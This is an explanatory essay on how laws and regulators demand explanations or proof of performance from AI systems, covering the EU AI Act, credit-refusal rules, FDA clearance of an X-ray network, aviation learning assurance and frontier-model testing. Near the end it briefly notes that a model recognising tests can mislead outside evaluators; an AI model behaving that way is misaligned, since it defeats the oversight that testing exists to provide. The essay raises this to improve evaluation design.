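Suppose a bank's network refuses loans to 1,000 people, 950 of whom would have failed to repay. That is a good record, but Maria, one of the 1,000, can't tell from it whether she is one of the 50 who would have repaid. If the bank tells her it refused the loan because of two missed payments in March, she can check whether they were hers or belonged to somebody with the same name. If they were hers but she was in hospital at the time, she can ask a person at the bank to reconsider. And if the refusal was fair, she knows what to do differently before she applies again.

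She only has to see the data to correct it, which is a matter of transparency. To contest the decision or change the next one, she has to know how the data affected the result, which requires some interpretability. A job applicant is in the same position if a screening program misreads the dates on a CV and finds a three-year gap.

The European consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that people can't challenge unfair or mistaken decisions if they don't know the reasons for them, and that the companies using the systems then escape scrutiny. *Enlightenment 4.0* (2025), a manual for businesses from Austria's social affairs ministry (Sozialministerium), says that people often need an explanation before they can claim compensation or go to court.

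### What the EU's AI Act requires

Most duties in the AI Act concern "high-risk" systems. The Act distinguishes the *provider*, which develops a system (here, the X-ray company), from the *deployer*, which uses it (the hospital). One article covers documents, another covers information for deployers, and a third covers explanations for the people affected. The European Commission's *Article 13* and *Article 86* give the wording of the last two, including the amendments of July 2026.

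| Article | Operative words | Who receives the information | Ground for trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | Technical documentation "shall be drawn up before that system is placed on the market" | Regulators and certifying bodies | Transparency |
| 13 | "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately" | Deployers | Transparency, including about reliability, and some interpretability |
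| 86 | "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role, and of "the main elements of the decision taken" | The person affected | Interpretability, for one decision |

The documentation under Article 11 must cover the system's general logic, main design choices, training data and test results. Article 11 gives patients and the public no right to see it. A regulator can use it to check what the company did, much as an auditor might search the training set for test patients.

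Article 13 also requires the instructions for use to state the level of accuracy the provider found in testing, the known circumstances that could change it and, "when appropriate", how well the system performs for particular groups. The hospital would therefore learn that the X-ray network finds 92 per cent of collapsed lungs and does worse on blurred images. Article 15 separately requires the accuracy to be adequate.

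The instructions need to cover the system's ability to explain its outputs only "where applicable". A provider could plausibly comply by telling radiologists that a score of 0.83 means about a 64 per cent chance of a collapsed lung, even if nobody knows how the network computed 0.83. NIST uses "interpretability" for this kind of explanation of what an output means. A regulator might read "interpret a system's output" more strictly, since the article requires an "appropriate type and degree" of transparency without defining it.

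Article 86 requires the deployer to give the explanation, so Maria would ask the bank rather than the firm that built its network. She has this right if the bank based its decision on a high-risk system listed in Annex III of the Act, the decision affected her significantly, and she considers the effect harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. Annex III includes systems for judging creditworthiness and recruitment systems. If the X-ray network missed a patient's collapsed lung, the patient would probably have no such right unless the network counted as an emergency triage system, which Annex III also lists.

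The bank has to explain the decision, which may involve more than the network. If a loan officer read the score and then decided, the bank could easily describe the officer's part. But if the officer just followed the score, the main elements of the decision are whatever determined the score, and a bank that can't identify them can explain little to Maria.

Article 86 applies only where no other EU law gives people the same right. According to a commentary from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and society, the article is likely to have limited practical effect because the EU's data protection law already provides an equivalent right.

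### When the duties begin

Most of the rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026. A few days before that date, the EU postponed them. The Official Journal of 24 July 2026 contains the new dates, in the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026):

- 2 December 2027 for the stand-alone systems listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring and recruitment
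- 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices

The X-ray network would normally fall under the later date. According to the regulation's preamble, the delay arose because technical standards were late and some member states had not set up their supervisory bodies in time.

These dates apply to Articles 11 and 13. Article 86 is in a chapter that the amendment did not postpone, so it applies from the general starting date of 2 August 2026, which Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* reproduces from the amended Act. However, the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk do not apply until December 2027, so it is doubtful whether Maria could rely on Article 86 before then.

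If a system was on the market before the relevant date, the Act applies to it only after "significant changes" in its design. Providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if the design hasn't changed. A private bank that installed a network in November 2027 and did not change its design could stay outside the rules indefinitely. It isn't obvious whether retraining the same network on new data would count as a significant change.

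According to SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026), the EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive has applied since 20 November 2026. It lets borrowers ask for a clear explanation, human involvement and a review of the decision when a lender uses automated processing of personal data to assess their creditworthiness. This right applies even when the decision rests only partly on automated processing, whereas the data protection law covers only decisions that rest solely on it.

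### A refused phone contract

The leading case on explanations is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). An Austrian phone company refused a customer, CK, a mobile phone contract worth €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her as not creditworthy. She asked how the agency had reached that result. According to the judgment, the agency told her only that it had given certain socio-demographic facts about her "equal weighting". The score it sent her even suggested that her credit was very good.

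The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that the agency had failed to provide this information. The city of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, then decided that the agency had done enough, although the agency had told CK nothing more.

CK went back to court, and the judges in Vienna asked an expert what the agency should disclose. The expert's list included CK's data, the mathematical formula, the value the agency had given her for each factor, and the ranges within which different people would get the same value. The expert also wanted the agency to disclose other scores it had calculated with the same formula in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information. The judges asked the EU's highest court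 whether the GDPR required all of this.

The Court of Justice held that CK has a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, so neither a complicated formula nor a description of every step is enough. The agency can't excuse itself by saying that its calculations are complex. The Court suggested that telling CK how far different data about her would have changed the result might be sufficient.

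The words "actually applied" in effect require the explanation to be faithful. The Court held that the agency must explain how the result that counted against CK came about. A plausible account of equal weighting would not satisfy the GDPR if the agency had calculated the score in some other way. Evidence of reliability, such as proof that the agency's scores predict unpaid bills very well, would not satisfy it either.

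The agency had also argued that its method was a trade secret. The Court held that a company making this claim must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. It found that an Austrian rule generally denying access whenever it would reveal a trade secret was incompatible with the GDPR. A court with the formula and an expert can also check whether a short, simple explanation is true, which CK has no practical means of doing.

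An earlier ruling prevents a company from avoiding these duties by buying its scores from somebody else. As Mondaq's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains, the Court decided in the 2023 SCHUFA case that a credit score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract.

### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

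American lenders had to give reasons long before they used neural networks. Congress amended the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in the 1970s to require a written statement of reasons, partly to discourage discrimination. Lenders send an *adverse-action notice* when they refuse an application, close an account or worsen its terms. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, the statement "must be specific and indicate the principal reason(s) for the adverse action". A lender can't just say that the applicant failed to reach the required score.

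The lender has to name the factors it actually used, but it doesn't have to explain how or why they counted against the applicant. In the official commentary's example, a lender must disclose "age of automobile" if it was a main reason, even if the applicant can't see what a car's age has to do with repaying a loan. So the law requires only enough interpretability to know which inputs mattered most, and it doesn't require those inputs to be sensible ones.

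The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency, applied these rules to opaque models in *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022). It concluded that a lender may not use a model that prevents it from giving specific and accurate reasons, and cannot defend itself by calling the technology "too complicated or opaque to understand". In a footnote, it added that lenders who rely on explanations that approximate a model must be able to confirm that the approximation is accurate, and that this might be impossible for some models.

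A second circular a year later dealt with vague reasons. Cooley's *CFPB Mandates Additional Specificity in Adverse Action Communications* (2023) explains that a lender that cut somebody's credit limit because of where they shopped could not just write "purchasing history". It would have to give details such as the type of shop or the goods bought.

The CFPB withdrew both circulars in May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents. In its Federal Register notice (2025), the agency said that the withdrawal is "not necessarily final", but that it will not rely on the guidance while reviewing it. The circulars only interpreted the law, so the Act and Regulation B still require specific and accurate reasons. Lenders no longer have a clear official statement that using an opaque model does not excuse them from giving such reasons. They also face less risk of enforcement, because the CFPB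 announced in the same notice that it would limit its enforcement to what statutes require. Other federal regulators and the states share some of the CFPB's powers.

PYMNTS's *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) reports a Federal Reserve warning in November 2026 that rent and employment records can act as proxies for unfair lending. The article adds that when another company's report contributes to a refusal, the lender must tell the applicant which company supplied it.

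Colorado is going further with an amended AI law that takes effect on 1 January 2027. *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026) reports that banks will have to disclose their use of AI, show customers all the data the AI used to refuse them, and let them correct mistakes. The state has since adopted rules that extend the law to loan servicing and debt collection, according to *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (PYMNTS, 2026). These duties are mostly about transparency and would help Maria if the missed payments were somebody else's.

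### One refusal with two principal reasons

A lender that wants to obey these laws still has to decide which reasons were the principal ones, and there may be more than one correct answer. Suppose that Maria's bank scores applicants with a formula that anyone can read:

score = 750 − max(100*m*, 80*c*) − 30*j*

Here *m* is 1 if the applicant has recently missed payments, *c* is 1 if their credit card balance is high, and *j* is 1 if they have been in their job for less than a year. Otherwise each is 0. The bank treats missed payments and a high balance as signs of the same problem, so it subtracts only the larger penalty. It approves everyone who scores at least 650. Maria has all three problems, so her score is 750 − 100 − 30 = 620.

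One attribution method changes a single fact at a time and records how much the score rises. Without the missed payments, Maria would still lose 80 points for her card balance, so her score would rise by only 20. Paying off the card alone would not change her score.

Another popular method calculates *Shapley values*, which come from game theory. It starts with an applicant who has none of the problems, adds the problems in every possible order, and averages the points that each one removes. Missed payments remove 100 points if added before the card balance and 20 if added after it, so their average is 60. The card balance removes 80 points if added first and none if added second, so its average is 40.

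| Fact about Maria | Points gained by changing it alone | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 20 | 60 |
| High card balance | 0 | 40 |
| Less than a year in her job | 30 | 30 |

The first method identifies her new job as the principal reason for the refusal, while the second identifies the missed payments and ranks her job last. Both methods represent the formula accurately, but the first measures the effect a single change would have, and the second divides up the 130 points she lost. Checking that an explanation is accurate, as the CFPB's footnote required, would therefore not determine which reason to put in the notice.

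The choice of method matters to Maria. If she stays in her job until she has been there a year, she will score 650 and get the loan. If she reads that missed payments were the main reason and clears only those from her record, she will score 640 and the bank will refuse her again. But the first method gives her no reason to pay off her card, although doing that and clearing the missed payments would raise her score to 720.

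The Dun & Bradstreet ruling suggests telling people how different data would have changed the result, which is closer to the first method. Regulation B doesn't settle which method to use, since its commentary lets lenders choose reasons by comparing an applicant either with everyone who applied or with those who only just passed. An American bank could list all three of Maria's problems, because notices commonly give up to four reasons. With 200 inputs, the two methods could produce quite different lists of four, and a bank might prefer the one that leaves out an embarrassing factor. The best notice would probably state both which facts lowered the score most and which changes would have led to approval.

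Neither method can establish whether the bank should penalise people for having a new job. SmarterArticles describes work by three German researchers who similarly conclude that the most popular explanation methods can't show a person whether the decision was wrong. Maria would need evidence about how often people in new jobs fail to repay, and perhaps a view about whether it is fair to count that against her.

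### Disclosure by frontier developers

Another group of laws applies to companies that build the most capable general-purpose models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. They must also publish a report with each new model and tell the state about serious safety incidents, normally within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, imposes similar duties from January 2027 but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident.

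The EU's rules on general-purpose models require providers to keep technical documentation for regulators and to give information to companies that build on their models. Providers of the most powerful models must also evaluate them and report serious incidents. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025. Stieffatre explains in *AI Act obligations officially enter into force in EU* that older models have until 2027 to comply and that the European Commission could not impose penalties before August 2026.

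All of these laws require transparency about the developer. Outsiders can learn from a published framework that a company tests whether its models could help someone make a biological weapon, what result would make it delay a release, and who makes that decision. A company can disclose all of this without knowing how its models produce their answers.

The disclosures are still useful for holding developers to account. California's SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a published framework is better evidence than an ordinary press release. A large developer that changes its framework significantly must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. However, developers may redact trade secrets, as long as they describe and justify the redactions where possible. On this point SB 53 is weaker than the Dun & Bradstreet ruling, under which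 an authority or a court decides what stays secret.

The amending regulation of July 2026 allows the AI Office, the European Commission body that oversees general-purpose models, to go beyond requesting documents. The office can order access to the AI systems it directly supervises and "explanations relating to" them. But for many questions about how a model works, the developer may have no good explanation.

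### Whether machines face a higher standard than people

*Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (John Zerilli and colleagues, 2019) argues that we may be asking too much of machines because we overestimate how transparent people are. Juries usually give no reasons. Judges and loan officers do, but they may be unaware of what really influenced them. The paper concludes that, since people accept stated reasons from one another, explanations of algorithmic decisions should take the same form, and that some proposed rules would demand more transparency than is necessary or helpful.

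Laws on individual decisions generally require only limited explanations. The Court of Justice did not require a full account of the algorithm, and Regulation B requires only the main factors behind a decision. American credit law also treats people and machines alike, since a loan officer who refuses an applicant after reading her file owes her the same notice as a bank that uses a neural network. EU law is less even-handed, because a customer has no right under the GDPR to an explanation of a shop assistant's reasoning if the assistant refuses her a phone contract without using any automated assessment.

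In *Algorithmic and Human Decision Making* (2022), Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh defend a double standard, arguing that algorithms should sometimes be more transparent than people. They apply the argument to automated transport. Suppose a self-driving car passes a stop sign because stickers on the sign caused the car's software to classify it as a speed limit. That classification is easy to give as the reason the car didn't stop, but engineers also need to know why a few stickers had this effect, or they can't tell which other signs are dangerous. We rarely need such an account of a human driver, because we already know roughly which signs people misread.

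This seems a good argument for giving engineers and regulators more information about machines, but it is less clear that Maria needs that information. She can use a reason such as missed payments whether it comes from a person or a network, as long as it is true.

There are two further reasons to expect more from the bank's network than from its loan officers. A loan officer's strange prejudice affects only the applicants that officer handles, whereas the same fault in the network affects every applicant. The network is also much easier to investigate. If Maria suspects that her surname counted against her, the bank can rerun her application with a different surname and compare the scores, but it can't make a loan officer forget the first application and decide again.

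## Laws and approvals that require demonstrated performance

A patient whose collapsed lung the network missed would gain little from reasons like those Maria can demand from her bank. Checking the network's performance before the hospital bought it would have helped more. Laws on medical devices and aircraft mostly require evidence of performance, which a manufacturer can often provide even for a product that nobody can fully explain.

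### The X-ray network before the FDA

To sell the network in the United States, the company needs clearance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the federal agency that reviews medical devices. The company first has to state the network's intended use, because this determines which rules apply. A network that only helps radiologists decide what to read first is "triage" software. The regulation, which FindLaw reproduces, limits this category to software that doesn't mark a spot on the image or remove anything from the reading queue.

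A network that drew a box around the suspected collapse would belong in a different category, detection aids. DeepHealth's Chest XRay, which the FDA cleared in September 2026, is one example, according to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026). A triage clearance would not cover a hospital's use of the software to send patients home without a radiologist's reading.

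Most companies take a route called 510(k), in which they show that their device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market. Two networks can be equivalent even if they work differently inside. The South Korean company VUNO compared its triage network with a rival's, relying partly on published descriptions of the rival's design. VUNO acknowledged that the algorithms might differ in minor ways, but said that a performance test had verified the accuracy of its own. The FDA cleared the network in November 2024 (FDA, 2024).

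The company must give the FDA a detailed description of its algorithms, including their main components and known limitations. This is transparency towards the regulator, but the regulation doesn't require anyone to explain why a particular X-ray gets a high score.

### What one clearance rested on

In July 2026, the FDA (2026) cleared CXRDetectAI, a network much like the invented one. It flags X-rays that may show a collapsed lung or fluid around the lungs. The manufacturer tested it on 839 stored X-rays not used in training, 190 of which showed a collapsed lung. Three US radiologists supplied the *reference standard*, the answers that count as correct. To pass, the network needed an AUC above 0.95, and the 95 per cent intervals for its sensitivity and specificity had to lie entirely above 80 per cent.

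| X-rays tested for a collapsed lung | Sensitivity (95% interval) | Specificity (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| All 839 | 97.4% (94.0 to 99.1) | 96.8% (95.1 to 98.0) |
| Showing tubes, implants or other medical devices | 98.5% (94.7 to 99.8) | 89.7% (81.3 to 95.2) |
| Of Black patients (17 X-rays) | 85.7% (42.1 to 99.6) | 90.0% (55.5 to 99.7) |

The network passed easily overall, with better figures than the device it was compared with. In the test, 23 per cent of the X-rays showed a collapsed lung, and about 90 per cent of the network's flags were right. At a hospital where 2 per cent of X-rays show a collapsed lung, only about 38 per cent of its flags would be right.

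The results for subgroups are much less certain. Only 23 of the 190 collapses were smaller than 3 centimetres, and these are the ones a radiologist is most likely to miss. The network found 91.3 per cent of them, but the confidence interval runs from 72.0 to 98.9 per cent. On the 17 X-rays from Black patients, the AUC was 0.850, below the pass mark for the whole test. The manufacturer called this figure "statistically fragile" and pointed out that the network had done well at detecting fluid in the same X-rays. The manufacturer is right that so few cases don't demonstrate a bias, but they don't rule one out either, and a larger sample would have been more useful.

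The manufacturer also offered an explanation for a weak result. Among patients without fluid around their lungs, the network wrongly flagged 19 per cent of X-rays from Fujifilm machines but only about 2 per cent of those from Samsung machines. The manufacturer attributed the difference to the way Fujifilm's machines render broad areas of light and dark. As evidence, it noted that the network was still good at detecting collapsed lungs on Fujifilm images, a task that depends on finer detail. The explanation is plausible. Engineers could have tested it by processing Samsung images in the Fujifilm style and checking whether the false flags increased, but the manufacturer's summary reports no such experiment. A hospital with Fujifilm machines should expect the false flags whether or not the explanation is correct.

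The test also did not fully measure the benefit to patients. The regulation requires evidence of effective triage, such as a shorter wait before a radiologist reads the urgent images. The manufacturer reported the software's running time, about nine seconds per X-ray on a remote server. A hospital where flagged X-rays then sit in the queue for an hour would see little improvement.

### Planned changes and monitoring

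A significant change to a cleared medical device normally requires a new submission. A company that wants to retrain a network regularly can instead give the FDA a *predetermined change control plan*, which describes future changes and how the company will test them. Once the FDA has reviewed the plan, the company can make the changes described in it without another submission (Fox, *FDA finalizes AI-enabled medical device life cycle plan guidance*). The final guidance on these plans is dated 18 August 2025 (National Law Review, *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP*, 2025).

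The X-ray company might plan to retrain its network every year on images from new machines. It could promise to release a new version only if it finds at least 90 per cent of collapsed lungs in a fresh test and does no worse than the old version on patients lying down. The FDA would then rely on the quality of the test, because the new version doesn't exist yet. Teaching the network to detect broken ribs would change its intended use, so the company would need a new clearance.

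The FDA's broader recommendations for AI devices, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, were published in January 2025 and are still a draft. In October, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reported that finalising the draft was among the agency's priorities for the coming year. The draft recommends measuring sensitivity, specificity and the share of flags that are right, and analysing subgroups, according to Fenwick's *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance*. It also recommends that companies describe their reference standard and show that their test data are independent of their training data.

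Mondaq's *AI May Make Your Device More Efficient* also raises the concern that a model may rely on correlations with no plausible biological mechanism. A model that relies on the "P" printed on portable X-rays is an example. Inspecting the model could help a company find this problem, so interpretability is useful here even though nobody has to explain the whole network.

The draft also recommends a plan for monitoring a device after release, because its performance "may change or degrade over time" (quoted in HealthExec's *FDA to hopeful marketers of AI-equipped medical devices*). Even if finalised, the guidance would only be a recommendation. The law requires manufacturers to report adverse events linked to their devices, but a network that gradually misses more collapsed lungs may never cause an event that anyone attributes to the device.

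Rules for generative AI, which produces text or images rather than a score, are at an earlier stage. In August 2026, the FDA (2026) asked for comments on a discussion paper that sorts devices by how independently they act and how serious a wrong output would be. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) suggests that businesses broadly like this approach, though the Chamber wants the framework refined.

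### Software whose basis a doctor can review

Some medical software needs no clearance. Under a law of 2016, decision-support software is not a medical device if it meets four conditions, which the agency interprets in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a final guidance document:

- It doesn't analyse a medical image, or a signal or pattern from equipment such as a heart monitor.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as symptoms, test results or published guidelines.
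- It gives recommendations to a health professional, without replacing or directing that person's judgement.
- It enables the professional to review the basis for the recommendations independently, and so not to rely primarily on them.

The X-ray network fails the first condition, even if its engineers can explain it well. A radiologist's written report counts as medical information, so software can analyse it and still meet that condition. The scoring sheet that adds up a radiographer's findings would therefore meet the first condition, but it would fail the fourth, because a collapsed lung can be an emergency and the FDA thinks professionals making urgent decisions are unlikely to have time to review the basis for a recommendation. A program that read the report of a healed collapse and listed follow-up options from a published guideline could meet all four conditions.

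The FDA revised this guidance on 6 January 2026. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) mentions earlier criticism of the 2022 version, which treated software as a device if it gave a single recommendation rather than a list of options. The FDA now says it won't enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. A program may estimate a patient's future risk of heart disease from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, but one that predicts a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours is still a device that the FDA intends to oversee.

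Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, found it unusual that the FDA made such changes without asking for public comment. The commissioner at the time said the aim was to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". The revision also removed most of the language that disqualified urgent uses under the third condition, though National Law Review pointed out a passage that still did. The FDA issued a correction on 29 January. Urgency still counts against software under the fourth condition.

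Software that uses machine learning can meet the fourth condition. The FDA recommends telling the professional in plain language which inputs the software uses, what general method it relies on, what data its developers used and how it performed in studies. The software should also show which facts about the patient matter and which are missing. In one of the FDA's examples, a program trained on 100,000 cases suggests what to do after a mammogram. It counts as a device because the doctor isn't told all its inputs, the make-up of its test data or the main variables behind each recommendation.

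### Whether a doctor's review can replace proof

A company whose software meets the four conditions never has to show the FDA that the software works, and the law leaves it to the doctor to notice when it doesn't.

This is reasonable when the doctor can check the recommendation against something else. If a program recommends a drug and cites the guideline, the doctor can read the guideline and see whether it fits the patient. It doesn't matter how the program found the guideline, just as it doesn't matter how a model found a proof that a separate program has checked.

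The arrangement is weaker when a recommendation is based on a statistical model. Suppose a program recommends a scan and lists the patient's age, weight and two blood results as the main reasons. The doctor can see from the list what influenced the recommendation, but not whether similar patients benefit from a scan. Study results would help, and the FDA recommends disclosing them, but the doctor would then be relying on evidence of reliability that no regulator has checked.

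Experiments also give little support to the idea that people rely less on a system when they can see its reasons. In the apartment-price study by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, seeing the model's formula made people worse at correcting its biggest error. That may not hold for doctors, but it is a reason to test the assumption. The FDA warns of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a computer's suggestion, and cites it as a reason to exclude urgent decisions, but people in the apartment study missed the error even though their task wasn't urgent.

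The guidance says that some developers may need to test whether professionals can review the basis for the software's recommendations. A better test would measure whether they catch mistakes. A developer could give doctors 20 cases with recommendations, four of them wrong, and show the reasons to only half of the doctors. If both groups follow three of the four wrong recommendations, the reasons don't help doctors catch mistakes, and the software needs the same proof of performance as any other device.

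### Article 15 of the AI Act

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires every high-risk system to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently throughout its life. The Act has no exemption for systems that explain their outputs.

Accuracy and robustness concern reliability. A robust system copes with errors, faults and inconsistencies, such as an X-ray file with a missing label, and Article 15 suggests backups as one way to achieve this. The article also covers systems that continue to learn in use, whose biased outputs could become their own future inputs. For example, if radiologists tended to agree with the network's flags and the company used their readings as new training labels, the network would learn to repeat its own mistakes.

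Cybersecurity concerns deliberate interference. An attacker might add mislabelled X-rays to the training set, or alter an image in a way that no radiologist would notice but that changes the score. Verifiers' proofs of local robustness could be useful evidence that a network resists the second kind of attack, within the small range of changes they cover.

Article 15 sets no numbers, and the word "appropriate" is vague. Technical standards are supposed to make the requirements more specific. Once the European Commission has cited a standard in the Official Journal, a provider who follows it is presumed to meet the requirements it covers. The Commission originally wanted the standards by April 2025. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC, the two European bodies writing most of them, adopted emergency measures to finish by the end of 2026. The standards were still late in July 2026, when the EU postponed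 the rules.

Existing international standards include ISO/IEC TS 4213, which describes how to measure the performance of classifiers, and ISO/IEC 24029-2, which describes how to use mathematical proofs to assess a neural network's robustness. Both cover only methods, so a company could follow them and still have a network that misses a third of all collapsed lungs. Somebody has to decide how many misses are acceptable for each use. A standard for all high-risk systems can hardly do this, since the right figure for a reading queue would be wrong for a system that sends patients home.

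### Learning assurance in aviation

Aviation regulators limit catastrophic failures to about one in a billion flight hours, a rate too low for testing alone to confirm. For ordinary software, they therefore rely on *development assurance*. Engineers write down what the software must do, trace every part of the code to one of these requirements, and test each part against its requirement. The more serious a failure would be, the more checks the software needs.

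A trained network doesn't fit this method, because nobody can identify the weights that implement a particular requirement. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) set out an alternative in its concept paper *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications* (2024). The paper covers systems that assist people or work in a team with them. In November 2025, EASA proposed more detailed rules on the same subject in a consultation document, NPA 2025-07.

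EASA's alternative is *learning assurance*, which moves much of the scrutiny from the code to the data and the training. For example, suppose a company wants to certify a network that finds the runway in a camera image. It would take roughly these steps:

1. Define the conditions in which the system may operate, such as daylight, a minimum visibility and a range of approach angles.
2. Derive requirements for the data from those conditions, and check that the images cover them, including rare combinations such as low sun on a wet runway.
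3. Record and justify the choice of network and training method.
4. Test the trained network on separate images, and estimate how well the result will hold for new ones.
5. Test it again after converting it to run on the aircraft's computer, since the conversion can change its outputs.

These steps rely on both transparency and reliability. The regulator needs test results and records of how the company chose its data and trained the network. The records give some reason to think the tests covered the right conditions, but they can't establish a failure rate of one in a billion.

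Engineers can also design the aircraft so that one faulty network can't cause a disaster by itself. Suppose the network gives a misleading position once in 10,000 hours, and a separate radio instrument fails to expose the error one time in 100,000. If the two fail independently, an undetected error occurs once in a billion hours. About 30,000 hours of testing without a failure would support the first figure, and conventional engineering evidence would have to support the second. The calculation is wrong if a single fault can affect both, such as the failure of a shared power supply. In its concept paper, EASA still anticipates limits on using machine learning in components whose failure would be catastrophic or hazardous.

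Explainability serves two purposes in this scheme. Engineers, certifiers and accident investigators need to understand the network's behaviour during development and after an incident. An explanation may show them where else the network would go wrong, as with the self-driving car that misread a stop sign. Pilots need something much simpler while using the system, such as a warning that fog has taken it outside its permitted conditions. An account of the network's layers would only distract them. Neither kind of explanation replaces evidence of performance, so a company that provided both would still have to complete the learning assurance.

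### Tests for frontier models

Developers of the most capable general-purpose models don't have to meet a failure target like aviation's. The AI Act requires providers of models that pose "systemic risk" to evaluate them, including with tests that try to provoke harmful behaviour, and to assess and reduce the risks. Companies that sign the accompanying voluntary code of practice, from July 2025, agree to have independent outsiders test such models, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough or the company can't find qualified testers. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments and disclose how far outsiders took part, but it doesn't require an outside test.

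Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed going further in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). Amodei opposes a general pause but wants legislation that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the companies and let the government block risky training. A developer would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

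| Measure | Status | Ground for trust |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation by the developer | Required in the EU for models with systemic risk | Reliability |
| Published summaries of risk assessments | Required in California for large developers | Transparency |
| Testing by outsiders | In the EU's voluntary code; Amodei would make it compulsory | Reliability, with less reason to doubt the tester |
| Evaluators inside the company | Proposed by Amodei | Transparency, which can support better tests |
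| Power to block training | Proposed by Amodei | None by itself; the government would need evidence from the other measures |
| Wait of 60 to 90 days | Proposed by Amodei | None by itself; it gives people time to collect evidence |

Outside testers have less to gain from a good result than the developer does, but a model that recognises tests can mislead them too. Evaluators inside the company could address this better if they had access to the model's training records and internal activity. For instance, they could check whether developers had trained the model on similar tests.

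A 90-day wait is long enough to find common failures. If 10,000 copies of a model ran throughout, they would accumulate 21.6 million hours of operation. If there were no failures and the tests resembled real use, this would show that serious failures occur less than about once in 7 million hours. A million copies in use would accumulate 7 million hours in about seven hours.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The term means regulation that serves the companies it is meant to restrain. Such rules could protect Anthropic and its largest rivals, some of whose leaders had backed Amodei's earlier call for a slowdown. A $5 million outside test, for example, would take 0.05 per cent of a $10 billion budget but 5 per cent of a $100 million one. Lawmakers could reduce this effect by applying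 the rules only to the most capable models. The wait would also hurt the leading companies most, since they have the strongest models to build with.

The charge of regulatory capture doesn't show that the tests would be uninformative, because a company can benefit from a rule that also makes its products safer. Capture would distort the test results more if developers could choose and pay their own evaluators, who might lose work by reporting bad results. An independent body could instead assign the evaluators and pay them from fees charged to every developer the rules cover.
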